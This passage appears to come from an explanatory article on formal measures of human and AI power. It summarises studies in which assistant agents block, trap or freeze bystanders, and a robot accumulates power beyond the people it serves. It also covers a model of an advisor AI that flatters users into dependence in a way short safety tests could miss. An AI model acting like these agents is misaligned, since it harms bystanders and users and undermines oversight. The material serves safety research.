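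Their algorithm finds the equilibrium by taking one agent at a time, holding the others fixed, and dividing that agent's power among its directions of control by water-filling. It repeats this until the divisions stop changing. The equilibrium it reaches can depend on the initial divisions. Suppose two agents can each push in two directions with a total power of 3, the sensor noise is 1, and each agent's pushes reach the other's sensor at full strength. If they use different directions, each has 1 bit of empowerment. If both split their power evenly, each has 0.68 bits, and neither can gain by changing alone. Shah and colleagues cite conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, but this example doesn't meet them.

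One test of the method used two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum had its own motor and sought control over its own angle. When one pendulum had a much stronger motor, it usually swung upright and held the other back. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated the other. If the right-hand pendulum acted to raise the left-hand one's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand one could stand up with motors too weak to lift it alone.

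The other test was a simulated flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. When they did only this, they all came to move in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent sought control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 where everyone else served a single leader, the leader's empowerment rose. The leader moved against the rest, who lined up with one another and gave up their freedom of direction.

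### Do a human's POWER and an AI's rise together?

POWER raises the same problem, since the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Harris dealt with this by assuming that an AI learns much faster than a human:

1. The human learns the best policy for each possible goal while the AI moves at random.
2. The human's policies are then frozen, and the AI learns its best response for each of its own goals.
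3. The human's POWER is how well the old policies do, on average, in the world with the trained AI. The AI's POWER is how well its new policies do.

The first experiments used a three-by-three grid, which allowed 81 combinations of positions for the two agents. Harris calculated both agents' POWER in each combination and measured the correlation. When the agents had identical goals, the correlation was 1. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI at the centre (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. When their goals were independent, the correlation was about −0.5, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The correlation between their rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation in POWER rose to zero.

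The agents conflicted, even though their goals were unrelated and they could pass through each other, because their rewards depended on where both of them were. The human therefore had preferences about the AI's position, while the AI moved to serve its own goals. If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation would have been 0. In most real environments, however, agents can get in each other's way, and the effect was stronger on a larger grid where Harris didn't let them share a square. The 0.2 threshold depends on how the experimenter mixes shared and independent goals. The code is available as a toolkit called POWERplay.

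In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what another loses. Stavrianos, supervised by Turner, defined a player's power as the highest average reward the player could get against the others' current strategies. In a constant-sum game, the players' powers add up to at least the total reward, and they equal it only at a Nash equilibrium.

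Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a point if they match, and Ben wins it if they differ. If Ann picks heads 80% of the time, Ben could win 80% of rounds by always picking tails, so his power is 0.8. If Ben picks heads 60% of the time, Ann could win 60% of rounds by always picking heads, so her power is 0.6. Their powers add up to 1.4 points, although only 1 point is available per round. If both pick heads half the time, each has a power of 0.5 and the total is 1.

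The total therefore falls as players improve, because each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes. Stavrianos takes this as a sign that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. It also means adding up individual scores can overstate what people could achieve at the same time. Most real situations aren't constant-sum, and *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* hypothesises that the scarcity of power depends on how well the players' goals align.

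### When helping one person harms another

An assistant that serves one person usually works around other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal and got a new one when they arrived. The assistant's training ignored the bystander and taught it either to maximise the user's effective empowerment, without knowing anyone's goal, or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

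Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if their empowerment over an episode was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
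| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

By this definition, even the smallest drop counts. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would therefore score about 50%, and only the 96% is far above that. The range of 27% to 56% for the empowerment-maximising assistant shows that it can harm bystanders, but not that it usually does. The measurement was also rough, because it covered only three steps ahead and treated everyone else, including the assistant, as moving at random, so it could miss deliberate blocking.

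The causes are clearer in the layouts with the largest losses. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. One that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them did not help the user. An assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

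Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They also suggest the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to remove a source of interference, while the other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random. Part of the drop to 27% may come from the comparison with a random assistant, which sometimes freezes the bystander too.

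One remedy is to train an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. The remedy requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, and someone must decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

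### Combining everyone's power into one number

A simple sum can still favour taking power from the person with less. If the user and the bystander have 2 bits each, giving the user 4 bits while cutting the bystander to 1 raises the sum from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, I, with a formula that gives more weight to those who have little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ is the inequality parameter. With ξ = 1:

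| First person | Second person | Sum of bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 bits | 1 bit | 5 | 0.83 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | 10 | −0.001 |

The last two rows illustrate that when two people have 1 bit each and one loses theirs, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. At 1 bit each, their terms are ½ and ½, which add up to 1. If one person drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone becomes 1. The other's term shrinks as they gain power but never reaches 0, so the total stays above 1 and P stays below 0.

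This holds only if the second person starts with at least 1 bit. If they start with 0 bits, the terms add up to 1.5, and raising the second person above 1 bit more than makes up for the other's loss.

The protection is also weak in a large population. With ξ = 1, it can fail once two other people benefit. Under the formula, taking the last bit from one person is worthwhile if a thousand others who have 1 bit gain 0.0015 bits each. In general, the formula protects the last bit against any gains to k others who have 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against gains to everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33, and the result would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

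The robot usually shares resources equally, unless dividing them would make them useless. Suppose a boat gives its owner 3 bits and half a boat gives nobody anything. The robot then gives the whole boat to one of the two people, because P is −0.17 if it does and −1 if it gives each person half.

Under this formula, adding anyone with finite power lowers P, because every person adds a positive term to the sum. Two people with 1 bit each have a P of 0, while four have a P of −1. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people and expect problems of population ethics in larger settings. If the set could change, a system that maximised P would have a reason to prevent births, and to let people die if the dead no longer counted.

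Heitzig and Potham add up 2^(−ηP) over all future moments, discounting later ones. A second parameter, η, controls how much the robot avoids periods of low power. Suppose two people can either take turns having 1 bit and 2 bits over two days, or both have 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow. Without discounting and with ξ = 1 and η = 2, taking turns gives a total of 1.125 and the other plan gives 1.25. The lower total is better, so the robot has them take turns. With η = 1, the plans tie. They also tie under an alternative Heitzig and Potham describe, in which the robot combines each person's power over time before combining across people. A third parameter makes the robot avoid uncertain futures.

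Nobody has tested this sharing of power in practice. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a robot helped only one person, fetching a key, unlocking a door and moving out of the way in all five training runs.

### The machine's own power

The sum leaves out the AI system, so the system can become much more powerful than the people it serves without affecting its score. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells people everything it finds, including things only the robot can understand. Suppose each discovery adds 1 bit to the power of those who can use it. If the robot makes ten discoveries and people can use two of them, they gain 2 bits and the robot gains 10, but the robot continues its research because P still rises.

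Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is a problem if human power is rising too. Their calculation includes what the robot expects to do with its power, but it assumes the robot will keep following its current policy. If that assumption is wrong, the robot could use the extra 8 bits for something else. They also suggest allowing only actions that don't reduce people's long-term power. That would prevent losses the robot can foresee, but it wouldn't limit the robot's own power.

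### Gaining power through advice

A system that can only talk gains power when people act on what it tells them. Oberman models this as reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the system's advice. The system can increase reliance with messages that, for example, flatter the person or encourage dependence. In Oberman's example, each such message closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, so 64 of them raise it from 0 to 47%.

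The advisor's reward is the person's approval. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so the advisor immediately loses 0.1 points of approval by sending it. In every later round, the person gives approval in proportion to their reliance on the advisor, up to 1 point for full reliance. The first such message raises reliance by 1% of full reliance, so it gains the advisor 0.01 points in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, these gains total 0.097 points over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15. The advisor's best strategy is therefore to build dependence in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

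If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the advisor builds dependence until reliance reaches about 47%, or about 90% with a discount factor of 0.99. The rewards are the same in both cases, so a safety test made up of short conversations could miss the behaviour.

Oberman measures the person's power by what they could still guarantee if the advisor gave the worst advice. Suppose someone relies on the advisor for half of their choices between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. They can then guarantee doing the valued task only half the time. If the advisor always recommends the easy task, their own choice works like the worn switch and gives them 0.32 bits of empowerment. If it always recommends what they would have chosen anyway, they have 1 bit. The guarantee is the same in both cases because it depends on what the advisor could do, as domination does for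 Pettit.

Checking each message before launch doesn't prevent the loss, because the check allows a message to change behaviour by as much as the current level of reliance, so every message passes automatically, even as reliance rises. A limit that the conversation can't change restricts how much of the guarantee a person can lose, but it can't reverse earlier effects, such as a move to another city on the advisor's recommendation. Wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence, but it doesn't help someone who trusts the system completely from the start. Both measures also make the system less useful.

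In Oberman's deliberately simple model, people either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway, so they can't use it to form a plan of their own. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that whole societies could lose power gradually, even if no AI system set out to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems can provide the same things more cheaply, people lose that leverage. Losing economic leverage also makes political leverage harder to defend. Oberman points out that a limit on reliance may not help here, because the people who would have to enforce it may depend on AI themselves.

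Measuring each person's power separately can miss a group's loss of power, as with the disenfranchisement that Bales describes. Suppose ten workers can stop a factory only if they all walk out. As long as the others keep working, each worker has 0 bits of control over whether the factory runs, but together they have 1 bit. If machines replace all ten, their individual scores for this outcome stay at 0 while the group's score falls from 1 bit to 0.

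Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also calculate the power of groups this way. Ten people can form 1,023 groups and thirty can form more than a billion, so someone would have to choose which groups to monitor, such as a workforce, a profession or an electorate.

Reliance is easier to monitor. Suppose an office rejects 20% of an AI system's recommendations in January and 2% in December. The staff may have stopped checking, or the recommendations may have improved. A manager could find out by inserting ten deliberately wrong recommendations each month. If the staff caught nine in January and only three in December, they have lost much of their ability to correct the system. Having them work without the system for a day each month would also show whether they could still do the job.
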